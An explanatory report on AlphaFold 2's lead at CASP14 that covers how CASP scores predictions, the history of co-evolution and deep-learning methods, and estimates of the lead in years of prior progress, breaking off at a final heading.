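# AlphaFold 2 at CASP14: how large one laboratory's lead in protein structure prediction was, and how fast others caught up

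## What is protein structure prediction, and how does CASP score it?

Protein structure prediction means computing a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids. Since 1994, researchers have measured progress in the field through CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, a blind test held every two years. AlphaFold 2, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, won the fourteenth round, CASP14, in November 2020 by a larger margin than any other winner in the contest's recent history.

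A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in twenty standard kinds. Biologists call each link of the chain a residue and write the chain as a string of letters, often a few hundred long. Inside a cell, most chains fold into a compact and fairly stable shape, and much of what a protein does depends on that shape. An enzyme, for instance, has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on. Many drugs work by binding to a particular spot on a protein, so drug designers want to know the shape of that spot. Oxford Protein Informatics Group's *CASP14*, a blog post by a doctoral student who attended the 2020 conference, describes finding the structure as one of several bottlenecks in this kind of drug discovery.

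Reading a protein's sequence is cheap and routine, but finding its shape by experiment is neither. In X-ray crystallography, a laboratory purifies the protein, crystallises it and works back from the pattern of scattered X-rays to the positions of the atoms. Many proteins never crystallise well. Even a good crystal gives incomplete data, because the detector records the strength of each scattered beam but not its phase, and the calculation needs both. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) needs no crystals and averages images of many frozen copies of the molecule. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) works on proteins in solution and yields distances between nearby atoms, mostly for smaller proteins. The Oxford post describes how Henning Tidow's group worked for about two years on the crystal structure of FoxB, a bacterial membrane protein. A predicted model from CASP14 then gave the group the starting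 point it lacked, and it finished within hours.

Experimenters deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive that held about 170,000 structures in 2020. Every prediction system in this report was trained on it.

Press reports often call structure prediction "protein folding", which confuses predicting the chain's final shape with explaining the physical process that produces it. In his long commentary *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), AlQuraishi, who builds prediction systems himself, regards the folding process as a separate scientific problem that nobody had solved and that might take five years or a hundred.

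Some scientists have argued that predicting a protein's final structure can't be separated from explaining how it folds. A 1968 paper held that a chain has far too many possible shapes to find the right one by trial, so it must follow a specific pathway. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, the organisers' overview of the round, call that argument fallacious because the chain's free energy falls steadily as it folds, which is enough to guide it. They also point to the many artificial proteins that fold correctly although their designers did not consider a pathway. In any case, CASP scores only the final structure, so an entrant could get full marks without knowing how the chain folds.

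### Templates and co-evolution

Predictors also use the sequences and structures of a protein's evolutionary relatives, which play no part in the physical folding of the chain. Related proteins tend to keep similar shapes long after their sequences have diverged. If the PDB contains a relative's structure, a program can use it as a template and adjust the parts that differ. For decades this method produced by far the most accurate models, and proteins without a template were harder to predict.

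For those targets, sequences alone still provide clues to the structure. A program searches large databases for relatives of the target protein and lines them up position by position in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA). Each row is one relative and each column is one position in the chain. The useful clues are pairs of columns that change together.

Suppose residue 20 of a protein is glutamate, which carries a negative charge, and residue 95 is lysine, which carries a positive one. They are 75 places apart along the chain but sit side by side in the folded protein, where their attraction helps to hold the structure together. If a mutation puts a lysine at position 20, the two positive charges repel each other, the fold loosens, and evolution favours descendants in which position 95 has switched to a negatively charged residue. Across many relatives, the alignment will then contain many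 glutamate–lysine and lysine–glutamate pairs but few lysine–lysine pairs. From these linked changes, known as co-evolution, somebody who has never seen the structure can guess that the two positions touch. The position numbers here are made up, but the glutamate and lysine follow an example in the Oxford post, whose author warns that real cases are rarely so clean.

Enough of these linked pairs can narrow the possible shapes a great deal, but the statistics require many sequences. Kryshtafovych and colleagues found that, for the hardest proteins in both the 2016 and 2018 rounds, the best models were less accurate when the alignments were shallower.

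### How CASP runs the test

CASP is a fair test only if predictors can't look up the answers, so it depends on experimental laboratories sharing protein sequences before they publish the structures. For CASP14, 39 such groups in 15 countries supplied targets. The organisers cancelled 14 targets. *Target Classification in the 14th Round of the Critical Assessment of Protein* (Kinch, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2021) reports that nine of these had no experimental structure in time for the evaluation, and that one had a template, an already known structure, with an identical sequence, so it would not have tested prediction.

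CASP14 released its first sequences on 18 May 2020 and closed the regular modelling season on 21 August. CASP's *Registration Instructions* set up two tracks. Human groups may combine expert judgement and software however they like, and usually have at least three weeks per target. Automatic servers must return a model within 72 hours, without human intervention. CASP publishes the servers' models soon after the 72-hour deadline, and *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* notes that human groups can use them in their own submissions. AlphaFold 2 entered as a human group and submitted no server models.

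Independent assessors then compare the models with the experimental structures. CASP bars assessors from competing in the parts they judge. In 2020 Andrei Lupas of the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen judged the high-accuracy models, and Nick Grishin of UT Southwestern judged the models of the hardest targets. David Baker, whose laboratory came second in CASP14, sat on CASP's scientific advisory board, but the board does not do the scoring, and all the models and analyses are public.

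According to Kryshtafovych and colleagues, 97 research groups from 19 countries took part in CASP14, submitting more than 67,000 predictions from 215 methods. A group may enter several methods, so the ranking tables are much longer than the list of groups.

The assessors score "evaluation units", and CASP14 had 96 of them. Many proteins consist of several domains, compact sections that fold more or less on their own and can shift relative to each other. If a model gets two domains right but the angle between them wrong, a comparison of the whole protein will mark most of it as wrong, so the assessors often split such proteins and score the parts. For one viral tail protein, T1061, however, they kept four domains together as a single unit, and the best score was 77.1 out of 100. When the same protein was scored as two separate pieces, the best scores were 88.0 and 89.6.

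CASP sorts the units by how much help the PDB offers.

| Class | What the PDB offers | Units in CASP14 |
|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy (template-based modelling) | A straightforward template | 27 |
| TBM-hard | A template that is harder to use | 31 |
| FM/TBM | Only remote structural relatives | 15 |
| FM (free modelling) | No detectable similarity to any known structure | 23 |

Free-modelling units can have folds that are already known. Kinch and colleagues judged only 10 of the 96 units to have a new fold, so at least 13 of the 23 free-modelling units could be seen to resemble a known structure once the experimental coordinates were available. The boundaries between classes also depend partly on how well the top twenty servers did on each unit, so a protein can count as easier because the software has improved. The assessors note that the servers' progress in CASP14 made the traditional classes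 harder to apply.

CASP's targets are not a random sample of proteins, and they change from round to round. For CASP17, under way in 2026, CASP tells laboratories that a protein is probably not worth submitting if DeepMind's later AlphaFold 3 already models it well. Comparing raw averages from different rounds is therefore not very informative, so the organisers plot accuracy against difficulty instead.

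### GDT_TS, RMSD and the summed z-score

CASP's main score is GDT_TS, the global distance test, total score. It looks at one atom per residue, the alpha carbon (Cα) in the backbone of the chain, and asks what share of these atoms the model puts close to their true positions. Close has four meanings: within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring Cα atoms along the chain are about 3.8 Å apart.) If P1 is the percentage of residues within 1 Å, P2 the percentage within 2 Å and so on, then

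GDT_TS = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) / 4

A model with 60% of its residues within 1 Å, 80% within 2 Å, 95% within 4 Å and all of them within 8 Å scores (60 + 80 + 95 + 100) / 4 = 83.75.

A program has to lay the model over the experimental structure before it can measure these distances, and there are many ways to do that. *A fully automated benchmarking suite to compare macromolecular complexes* describes the usual procedure. The program picks a short stretch of the chain and finds the rotation and shift that fit it best. It applies that movement to the whole model, collects every residue that now lies within the cut-off, and fits again on this larger set. It repeats this until the set stops changing, then starts over from other stretches and keeps the largest set. A badly placed loop drops out of the set, so it can't spoil the fit.

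In AlQuraishi's rough guide to the scale, random predictions score around 20. A model at about 50 has the general layout of the chain right, and at about 70 the layout is accurate. Scores rise above 90 only when the small details are also right. Kryshtafovych and colleagues say the fold is usually correct above 50, while the Oxford post puts a correct fold at around 60.

A score of 100 would mean agreement with the experimental structure, which has errors of its own. Randy Read of Cambridge explains where CASP's idea of experimental accuracy comes from in *alpha-Fold 2*, a mailing-list thread among crystallographers (Betts, 2020). Models that copy a very close relative already score 90 to 95, and extrapolating to an identical protein does not raise that much. Read adds that even careful repeat determinations of the same protein tend to differ by 0.4 to 0.8 Å. Crystal packing can also distort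 a protein. In seven CASP14 targets, an assessor examined 105 residues where good models disagreed with experiment. Of these, 64 lay close to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which had probably pushed them out of their natural position. The last five points on the scale may therefore reflect experimental error or crystal distortion rather than mistakes in the prediction.

GDT_TS is an average, so it also loses information. A model with every residue 1.5 Å off scores 75, the same as a model with three quarters of its residues perfect and the rest more than 8 Å off. Either could be far more useful to a biologist, depending on which part of the protein they are interested in. *A polynomial time algorithm for computing the area under a GDT curve* argues that four cut-offs sample the full accuracy curve too sparsely to rank models reliably. The score also uses only Cα atoms, so it ignores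 the side chains, which distinguish one amino acid from another and do much of the chemistry.

The older measure, and the one most biologists know, is the root-mean-square deviation (RMSD). It is the square root of the average squared distance between matching atoms when one structure is laid over the other. It is measured in ångströms, and lower is better. Squaring gives large errors much more weight. For example, a model of a 100-residue chain might have 95 residues 0.5 Å off and a loose tail of five that points the wrong way, 20 Å off. On the superposition that fits the 95, its RMSD is about 4.5 Å. A mediocre model with every residue 3.5 Å off has a better RMSD, 3.5 Å. GDT_TS ranks the two as most people would want, giving the first model 95 and the second 50.

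That weakness matters less when models are good throughout. Kryshtafovych and colleagues judged almost all of the best CASP14 models close enough to the experimental structures for RMSD to be a suitable measure. They report that a GDT_TS of 90 corresponds to an RMSD of roughly 1.5 Å, and 80 to about 2.5 Å. The "resolution" of an experimental structure is also given in ångströms, often around 2.5, but it describes how fine a detail the experimental data can show, not the typical error in an atom's position. The Oxford post at first compared the two, then added a correction after readers objected.

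CASP ranks entrants by z-scores. A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a model's score is above or below the average of all entrants on the same protein. If the average is 50 and the standard deviation is 10, a model that scores 75 has a z-score of 2.5. According to CASP's *TS Analysis*, the organisers first compute z-scores for each group's first-choice model. They then discard models with z-scores below −2 and recompute the z-scores from the rest, so that a few very poor models do not distort the average. Next, they set a floor of either −2 or 0 and raise any lower z-score to it. A group's total is the sum of its z-scores over all units. The underlying score can be GDT_TS or a formula devised by the assessors.

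Ranking groups by summed z-scores rewards them for modelling more units as well as for accuracy. The CASP14 table covers 92 units, and judging by the totals in the version with the floor at −2, a group loses two points for each unit it doesn't model. An entrant named FOLDYNE modelled only one unit and did well on it, with a z-score of 0.73. It ranks sixth by average z-score but 144th out of 146 by sum, with a total of −181.27.

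A more serious problem with z-scores is that they don't measure absolute quality. A model that scores 60 in a field that averages 40 with a standard deviation of 10 gets a z-score of 2, and so does a model that scores 90 in a field that averages 88 with a standard deviation of 1. The first may have the right fold where most others failed, while the second is only slightly better than other near-perfect entries. AlQuraishi declined to reproduce the CASP14 z-score table largely for this reason. He found it hard to interpret beyond the fact that AlphaFold 2 did much better than anyone else. Z-scores are also calculated relative to each round's entrants, so they can't be used to track the field over time, whereas GDT_TS can once target difficulty is taken into account.

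## How fast was accuracy improving before 2020?

Accuracy on CASP's hardest targets rose unevenly, from essentially random in 1994 to a GDT_TS of about 60 in 2018. It improved quickly in the first few rounds, then hardly at all for about ten years. Much of the total gain came in two rounds, CASP12 in 2016 and CASP13 in 2018. Any estimate of the usual rate of progress therefore depends on which years and whose models it includes.

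### Best model or best group

The CASP organisers plot accuracy against target difficulty for each round, using the best model that any group submitted for each target. In his 2018 blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, AlQuraishi instead plotted the mean GDT_TS of each round's two top-ranked groups on free-modelling targets.

The organisers' best-model series gives higher numbers because it can pick a different winner for each target. Suppose group A scores 70 and 30 on two targets and group B scores 30 and 70. Each group has a mean of 50, but the best-model series shows 70. A biologist with a new protein could not have reliably obtained that 70, because nobody knew in advance which group's model would be better. In CASP13 the two series differed a good deal in which models they counted. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) credits AlphaFold 1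 with the best model for only about a third of the targets, although it won the hardest category.

Estimates of the rate of improvement also differ. In their overview of CASP13, Kryshtafovych and colleagues report very limited overall improvement in the rounds just before 2018, while AlQuraishi reports a substantial rise in 2016. This is probably because good models of hard targets used to come from many different groups. The best-model curve was therefore already well above any single group's results, and had less room to rise when one method became more consistent.

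The organisers published curves rather than an average for each round, so the table gives rounded numbers where they exist and verbal descriptions elsewhere. AlQuraishi's post gives ratios, not scores. The two figures for the winner are approximate and come from an anonymous reader's summary of the post (automatic-ally, 2018, in *Thoughts on AlphaFold @ Casp13*). The last column shows contact precision, the share of the best group's most confident contact predictions that were right.

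| Round | Year | Best models, hardest targets (GDT_TS) | Winner's mean, free modelling (GDT_TS) | Contact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASP1 | 1994 | Essentially random | – | – |
| CASP2–5 | 1996–2002 | Rising from a low base | – | About 20% |
| CASP6–10 | 2004–2012 | Little change | Roughly flat | About 20% |
| CASP11 | 2014 | Little change | Small rise | Slightly higher |
| CASP12 | 2016 | About 40 | About 40 | 47% |
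| CASP13 | 2018 | Above 60 | About 58 | 70% |

### From 1994 to 2012

In the first round, even predictors who had a template struggled to produce a model closer to the target than the template itself, and minimising a model's energy to improve it tended to make the errors worse. CASP2 went a little better, and Lupas and colleagues recall an assessor joking that "failure can no longer be guaranteed". Between 1998 and 2002, better search tools let predictors find more distant relatives of a target, which provided templates for proteins that had seemed to have none. This mostly helped with targets of intermediate difficulty.

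For proteins without a template, the leading method was fragment assembly. David Baker's group built its program Rosetta around it in 1997. Rosetta collects pieces of known structures, three and nine residues long, that suit each stretch of the target's sequence. It then swaps pieces at random, mostly keeping the changes that lower an approximate energy score, and usually takes its answer from the largest cluster of similar shapes. The method had some impressive successes with small proteins but did not scale to larger ones, because a longer chain has vastly more possible shapes and the energy score was too crude to pick out the right one.

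Simulating the physics directly was even less practical. Pearce and Zhang's review, *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem*, dates the first successful prediction of this kind to 1998. The protein had 36 residues, the simulation took two months of processor time on a parallel supercomputer, and the result was still 4.5 Å off.

Accuracy did improve a little during the flat stretch. From 2006, Yang Zhang's program I-TASSER regularly produced models closer to the true structure than the templates it started from. Earlier assessors had complained that nobody could do this. The organisers also found modest gains between 2002 and 2016 in the parts of a protein that its main template doesn't cover. These improvements didn't raise the scores for the hardest targets much.

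### Co-evolution statistics

Researchers had tried since the early 1990s to use linked mutations to predict which residues are in contact, and for many years about four out of five of their predictions were wrong. CASP counts two residues as in contact if their beta carbons, the first atoms of their side chains, are within 8 Å of each other. It scores a group's L/5 most confident predictions for pairs at least 24 places apart, where L is the number of residues in the chain. For a 150-residue protein, that means 30 predictions, of which six would be right at 20% precision.

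Much of the trouble came from indirect links. If residue A touches B and B touches C, a mutation at A can force a change at B, which then forces one at C. A and C look linked although they may be far apart. The early methods examined one pair of positions at a time, so they could not distinguish these indirect links from real contacts.

The solution was to model all pairs together. A Potts model, which comes from statistical physics, gives every possible sequence a₁, a₂, …, a_L the probability

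P(a₁, …, a_L) = (1/Z) · exp[ Σᵢ hᵢ(aᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(aᵢ, aⱼ) ]

Here hᵢ(a) is the preference of position i for amino acid a, and Jᵢⱼ(a, b) is the extra preference of positions i and j for having a and b together. Z makes the probabilities add up to one. A program looks for values of h and J that reproduce how often each amino acid, and each pair of amino acids, occurs in the alignment. If the couplings between A and B and between B and C already explain why A and C vary together, the coupling between A and C can stay near zero. The program then predicts that the most strongly coupled pairs of positions touch.

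This takes a lot of data. Each Jᵢⱼ is a 21-by-21 table, covering the twenty amino acids and a gap, so a protein of 100 residues has 4,950 pairs and more than two million coupling values. The organisers say that accurate predictions needed at least several hundred suitable sequences. *AlphaFold at CASP13* (2019), the peer-reviewed version of AlQuraishi's post, traces the basic method to the late 1990s, when researchers could validate it only on simulated data because large enough protein families were not yet available. The method became useful for real proteins around 2010, after sequence databases had grown much larger.

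Even then, the winning group at CASP gained little at first, because most free-modelling targets in 2014 had shallow alignments. In 2016, contact precision reached 47%, almost double the 2014 figure. The organisers call this one of the biggest single improvements in any CASP measure and think the main cause was the proper handling of indirect links.

### Deep networks, then distances

Deep neural networks first appeared in CASP in 2012, according to *Protein tertiary structure modeling driven by deep learning and contact distance prediction* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2019). The early networks made a prediction for each pair of residues from a small window of sequence around it, and they could not outperform a good shallow network that combined the output of several co-evolution programs.

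Jinbo Xu's group changed this with RaptorX-Contact, which it developed around the 2016 round and published in 2017. The program treated a protein's contact map as an image in which every pair of residues is a pixel, and labelled all the pixels together. It used a residual network, a design from image recognition in which each block adds its output to its input. This lets training signals pass through many layers without fading, and RaptorX-Contact had about 60. Its inputs were much the same as those of other programs, but it could make better use of the whole map. For instance, two strands that lie side by side produce a line of contacts, so an isolated contact in the wrong place is suspect.

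The method was not ready to affect the 3D models of CASP12, in 2016, and the winner there made little use of deep learning. The 2016 rise in model accuracy therefore came more from statistical methods, and the 2018 rise more from deep networks. By CASP13, in 2018, several groups had deep networks with similar performance, and the best contact precision reached 70%. For ten of the 31 free-modelling targets, the best predictions had no wrong contacts in the tested set. The networks also needed fewer sequences than the purely statistical methods.

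A contact map still throws away a lot of information, because residues 9 Å apart and residues 30 Å apart both count as "not in contact". Shortly before the CASP13 results came out, Xu published a version of RaptorX that predicted distances instead. For each pair of residues, it gave probabilities for a series of distance ranges, such as 10% for 4 to 4.5 Å. It used these to calculate the mean and variance of the distance, from which it set an upper and a lower limit. An existing program, CNS, then looked for a structure within the limits. AlQuraishi remembers talk that Xu would win CASP13.

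### How AlphaFold 1 worked

DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that, much like its rivals, starts with co-evolution statistics from an alignment. Co-author David Jones of University College London had led some of the earlier academic work on co-evolution.

These statistics go into a residual network with 220 blocks, which gives a probability for each of 64 distance ranges for every pair of residues. The network processes the map of residue pairs in regions of 64 by 64 residues and combines the results into a full set of predictions, which the team calls a distogram. A second output predicts the torsion angles, the backbone rotations that determine the chain's path.

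The next step turns these probabilities into a potential, a score that is low when a structure agrees with the predictions. Leaving out the smoothing, the distance part for a structure with distances dᵢⱼ is

V = −Σ [ log P(dᵢⱼ | sequence, alignment) − log P_ref(dᵢⱼ | length) ]

If the network gave a 50% probability to a pair's current distance, the first term adds about 0.7 to the potential. If it gave only 1%, the term adds 4.6, so contradicting a confident prediction carries a large penalty. P_ref comes from a smaller network whose input includes neither the sequence nor the alignment. That network learned which distances are common in proteins of that length, and subtracting this reference leaves what is specific to this protein. The team also added a term for the torsion angles and one from Rosetta that keeps atoms from overlapping.

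AlphaFold 1 then folds the chain by gradient descent. It calculates how a small turn of each torsion angle would change the potential, turns all the angles to lower it, and repeats. After a few hundred steps the structure stops changing much. Another structure may have a lower potential, so the program starts again many times, often from slightly disturbed copies of its best structures, and keeps the result with the lowest potential. Finally, Rosetta adds the side chains.

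Gradient descent had a poor reputation for this job because it easily gets trapped in false minima. Pearce and Zhang explain that it works when there are many restraints, typically more than 20 to 50 per residue, which smooth those minima out. A distogram provides many restraints because it covers every pair of residues in the protein. AlQuraishi reports that DeepMind began with more complex approaches, including fragment assembly, and discovered halfway through the contest that plain gradient descent was enough. Senior, Evans and colleagues, in *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks*, describe three systems behind the CASP13 entry, all guided by predicted distances.

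The system's accuracy depended mostly on the distance term. The team measured accuracy with the TM-score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rates how well the overall shape matches. The average score on 377 test proteins was about 0.64, and it fell to 0.27 without the distance term. Removing the reference correction, the torsion term or the Rosetta term made only a slight difference. This test doesn't support AlQuraishi's 2018 belief that the reference correction had a large effect.

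### The size of the 2018 step

AlphaFold 1 reached a TM-score of at least 0.7 on 24 of 43 hard domains, and the next best method did so on 14. The 43 domains include 12 from the intermediate FM/TBM class. On the free-modelling targets alone, AlphaFold 1's summed z-score was 52.8, compared with 36.6 for the next group, counting the best of each group's five models. On template-based targets, it ranked fourth when judged by first-choice models, even though it used no templates. Zhang's group won that category.

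AlQuraishi compared the gain at CASP13 with the average gain per round between CASP10 and CASP12. AlphaFold 1 gained about 1.8 times the average, while the runner-up, Zhang's server, gained almost exactly the average. With the approximate scores of 40 and 58, this implies a usual gain of about 10 points, a gain of 18 for AlphaFold 1, and a runner-up score near 50. On GDT_HA, a stricter score that halves all four distance cut-offs, the rise was from 27 to 40. That was also an unusually large step, but it left the models far from experimental accuracy.

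The ratio of 1.8 uses a baseline of only two rounds, with a small gain in 2014 and a large one in 2016. AlQuraishi put the 2016 gain at about the same absolute size as that of AlphaFold 1, DeepMind's first entry, and added that the 2016 gain was arguably harder to achieve from a lower starting point. Had he included the flat decade in the baseline, the usual gain would have been much smaller and AlphaFold 1 would have looked far more exceptional. He warned readers not to put much weight on the figures, but still called AlphaFold 1's result an anomalous leap. He thought that if the new pace continued, predictors might get the overall shape right in about two more rounds.

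*Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, a 2026 essay by couteiral, who joined the field in 2017, credits AlphaFold 1 with advancing template-free prediction more in one round than the field had in a decade. That claim doesn't fit AlQuraishi's series, in which academic groups gained roughly 20 points between 2012 and 2016. It fits the organisers' best-model curves better, but most of the models on the CASP13 curve came from groups other than DeepMind.

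The organisers found that the average difficulty of free-modelling targets had barely changed over three rounds, so easier proteins do not explain the rise in accuracy in 2018. The rise was not limited to one laboratory either, since the organisers saw a similar though smaller improvement when they averaged the six best groups on each target. Abriata, Tamo and Dal Peraro (2019), who assessed the hard targets, describe the rise in *A further leap of improvement in tertiary structure prediction in CASP13* as building on progress that began with CASP11.

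### The rivals on the eve of CASP14

After CASP13, the other groups had a fairly clear idea of what to do next. Xu had predicted distances but used a simple method to build the structure, while Zhang had a sophisticated folding program but gave it only contacts. AlQuraishi guessed that about half of AlphaFold 1's advantage came from simple ideas and half from the engineering of its network. If he was right, academic groups could catch up fairly soon.

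Baker's group released trRosetta in 2019. Like AlphaFold 1, it uses a deep residual network to predict distances between residues and gradient descent to build the structure. Its main addition is that the network also predicts the angles at which each pair of residues face each other. Distances alone cannot distinguish a protein from its mirror image, and some arrangements, such as paired strands, require residues to be at particular angles as well as close together. couteiral considers trRosetta the Baker laboratory's first real deep-learning paper and a follow-up to AlphaFold 1. The group used both distance and orientation restraints in its Rosetta entry for CASP14.

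Zhang's group also switched from predicting contacts to predicting distances. Its new network, DeepPotential, had 50 residual blocks and predicted distances, orientations and hydrogen bonds at the same time. Training on several features together improved the distance predictions. The group's two established programs, renamed D-I-TASSER and D-QUARK, then used the predictions to assemble structures. D-I-TASSER was the best automatic server in CASP14. Zhang's own review attributes a significant gain to the predicted hydrogen bonds, especially for targets without templates.

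The Chinese technology company Tencent entered a third strong competitor, tFold, whose network had 600 residual blocks, more than ten times as many as DeepPotential's. Its developers found that the extra depth helped only slightly, so there was little left to gain from enlarging the 2018 design. The tFold server was public, and other entrants relied on it. For one membrane receptor in CASP14, 12 of the 20 highest-ranking groups submitted tFold's model as their best answer, a few of them with minor changes.

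With this work, an academic field that had gone ten years with almost no gain on hard targets caught up with DeepMind's first system in a single round. Kryshtafovych and colleagues find in their CASP14 overview that groups other than DeepMind had overtaken AlphaFold 1's 2018 level. The automatic servers alone roughly matched the best that all groups together had achieved in CASP13.

The leading academic systems still worked in two stages. One network predicted distances and angles, and a separate program built a structure from them, so training could not correct the network for errors in the final structure. A few researchers had tried to train a single network to go from sequence to structure, with poor results. AlQuraishi entered one in CASP13 that used no co-evolution data. It did badly, and CASP's software at first rejected its raw models because their angles were physically impossible.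 DeepMind tested a similar network that year, but it placed distant parts of the chain badly, so DeepMind used it only to generate short fragments.

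## How far above the trend did AlphaFold 2 land?

AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS on CASP14's free-modelling targets was 87.0. AlphaFold 1 had reached 58.9 two years earlier, and the best group in 2016 had reached about 40. AlphaFold 2 was therefore one to four years ahead of the trend at the pace of the rounds just before 2020, or several decades ahead at the pace of the flat decade before 2012.

### The CASP14 scores

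AlphaFold 2's median score across all targets, easy and hard, was 92.4. AlphaFold 1's was 68.5, according to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021), which is also the source of the hard-target medians. DeepMind's own account, *Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), covers 92 domains. The best of the five models for each domain scored above 70 on 87 of them and above 90 on 58.

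Whether the PDB contained a related structure hardly mattered any more. The organisers' curve of best models, nearly all of them AlphaFold 2's, falls from about 95 for the easiest targets to about 85 for the hardest. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that every TBM-easy unit reached at least 90. Three quarters of the free-modelling units reached 80, and about 30% passed 90.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), the main paper on the system, reports a median backbone error of 0.96 ångströms (Å) for AlphaFold 2 and 2.8 Å for the next best method. For comparison, a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. With side chains included, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å. AlQuraishi's *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* gives AlphaFold 2 a median backbone error of 1.6 Å. The two backbone errors probably differ because the 0.96 Å figure covers only the best-fitting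 95% of residues in each domain.

AlphaFold 2's summed z-score was 244.0, and that of the next group, David Baker's, was 90.8. The abstract of DeepMind's CASP14 paper gives the cut-off for z-scores as ">2.0", evidently missing a minus sign. *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* puts the runner-up's average z-score at 1.00, which would be impossible if only scores above 2.0 counted. CASP also publishes a table with the floor at −2.0, and the assessors' slides (Kinch, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, in *3D assessment*) label their totals that way. The overview gives the runner-up's total as 92.1, probably from the version with the floor at 0, which penalizes bad models less.

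The TM-score gives a better idea of the gap between the groups than the z-score total does, because a total 2.7 times as high doesn't mean models 2.7 times as accurate. The review *Protein Structure Prediction* compares AlphaFold 2 with five leading rivals on 87 targets.

| Class | AlphaFold 2 | Best of the five rivals | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TBM-easy | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| TBM-hard | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
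| FM/TBM | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| FM | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

Rivals often predicted the right fold even when AlphaFold 2 scored higher. On one piece of a viral RNA polymerase, AlphaFold 2's first model scored 78.8 and the Zhang server's scored 70.8. In their slides, the assessors remarked that the advantage here seemed to be "all about the details". The gap was much larger on other targets. For ORF8, a coronavirus protein, AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0, while the rival model on the slides scored 42.9, just short of the 45 that the assessors counted as a correct fold. *Cryo-EM targets in CASP14* lists five domains for which exactly five submitted models passed 70. Each group may submit five models per target, so AlphaFold 2 could have supplied all of them.

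AlphaFold 2 won 88 out of 97 targets by AlQuraishi's count, and the organisers say that another group scored higher on only four. The two counts agree, because 88 wins and four losses make 92, the number of domains in DeepMind's account. The 97 probably includes units for which AlphaFold 2 had no ranked model. In 2018, AlphaFold 1 had been best on about a third of targets.

### Converting the jump into years

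AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to help forecast AI, has a standard way to express a jump in years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* compares each new record with what the earlier trend would have produced by that date. If the old record is x₀, the new one x₁, the past rate of progress r per year and the time between the records t years, the size of the jump is

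D = (x₁ − x₀) / r − t

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* measures the size of a jump by how many years ahead of the previous trend it is. In its example, a measure that has been rising by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. The 200-unit rise would have taken 100 years at the old rate, so the jump is 95 years. The investigation calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of at least 100 years large, and adds "robust" if the new point clearly departs from a well-established trend. AlphaFold 2 is not among its cases because the group published its main results in April 2020, seven months before the CASP14 results.

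For the hard targets, x₁ − x₀ is 87.0 − 58.9, or 28.1 points, and t is two years, so the result depends only on r.

| Past rate taken from | Points per year | Years of progress | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 1's gain, 2016–2018 | 9.5 | 3.0 | 1 year |
| Usual gain per round, 2012–2016 | 5 | 5.6 | 3.6 years |
| Whole history, 1994–2018 | 1.6 | 17 | 15 years |
| Flat decade, 2002–2012 | 0.5 (assumed) | 56 | 54 years |

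The first row uses the 2016 and 2018 scores above. The second uses the gain of about 10 points per round implied by AlQuraishi's 2018 comparison. The third assumes the essentially random predictions of 1994 would have scored about 20, his figure for random models. The last rate is only an illustration, because he calls the curve "basically flat" and a flat line would make the lead infinite. The inputs also mix means with medians, so the decimals don't mean much. The lead passes the ten-year threshold only if the past rate is below about 2.3 points a year.

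AI Impacts has a rule that helps to choose between these rows. After one surprisingly large step, it keeps the old trend as its baseline, but after two in a row it treats the faster pace as the new trend. Hard-target accuracy had risen steeply in both 2016 and 2018, so under this rule the baseline for 2020 is the recent pace, and AlphaFold 2's lead of one to four years is not a discontinuity.

The 2016 step may better qualify as a break from the trend. It was the larger of two gains that together came to about 20 points, so it was worth at least about 10. At half a point a year, a gain of that size would have taken about 20 years, but it took two. It made no headlines, and the winner was an academic group.

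The size of a lead depends on the baseline for other technologies too. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the Great Eastern, a steamship of the 1850s about five times as heavy as any before it. The ship was about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the trend for warships, which had been growing along a curve that steepened towards infinity. The lead of nuclear weapons doesn't depend on the choice of trend. Explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, and the first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT.

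GDT_TS also can't go above 100, which limits how large a lead can be. A perfect score would have been a rise of 41.1 points from 58.9. At the recent pace of 5 points a year, that rise would take 8.2 years, which is 6.2 years longer than the two years between CASP13 and CASP14. Measured against that pace, no result in 2020 could have passed the ten-year threshold.

One way around this is to measure the share of the remaining error that each round removed. On hard targets, the shortfall from 100 was about 60 points in 2016, 41 in 2018 and 13 in 2020. AlphaFold 1 removed just under a third of the shortfall, and AlphaFold 2 removed more than two thirds of what remained. If each later round had removed the same share as AlphaFold 1, the shortfall would have taken three rounds to fall from 41 to 13. AlphaFold 2 did it in one, which put it about four years ahead. Between 2012 and 2016, the shortfall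 fell only from roughly 80 to 60. At that rate, the same improvement would have taken eight rounds, giving AlphaFold 2 a lead of 14 years. That lead is over the threshold, but it depends on a 2012 score of about 20, which is a rough reconstruction.

### What AlQuraishi had expected

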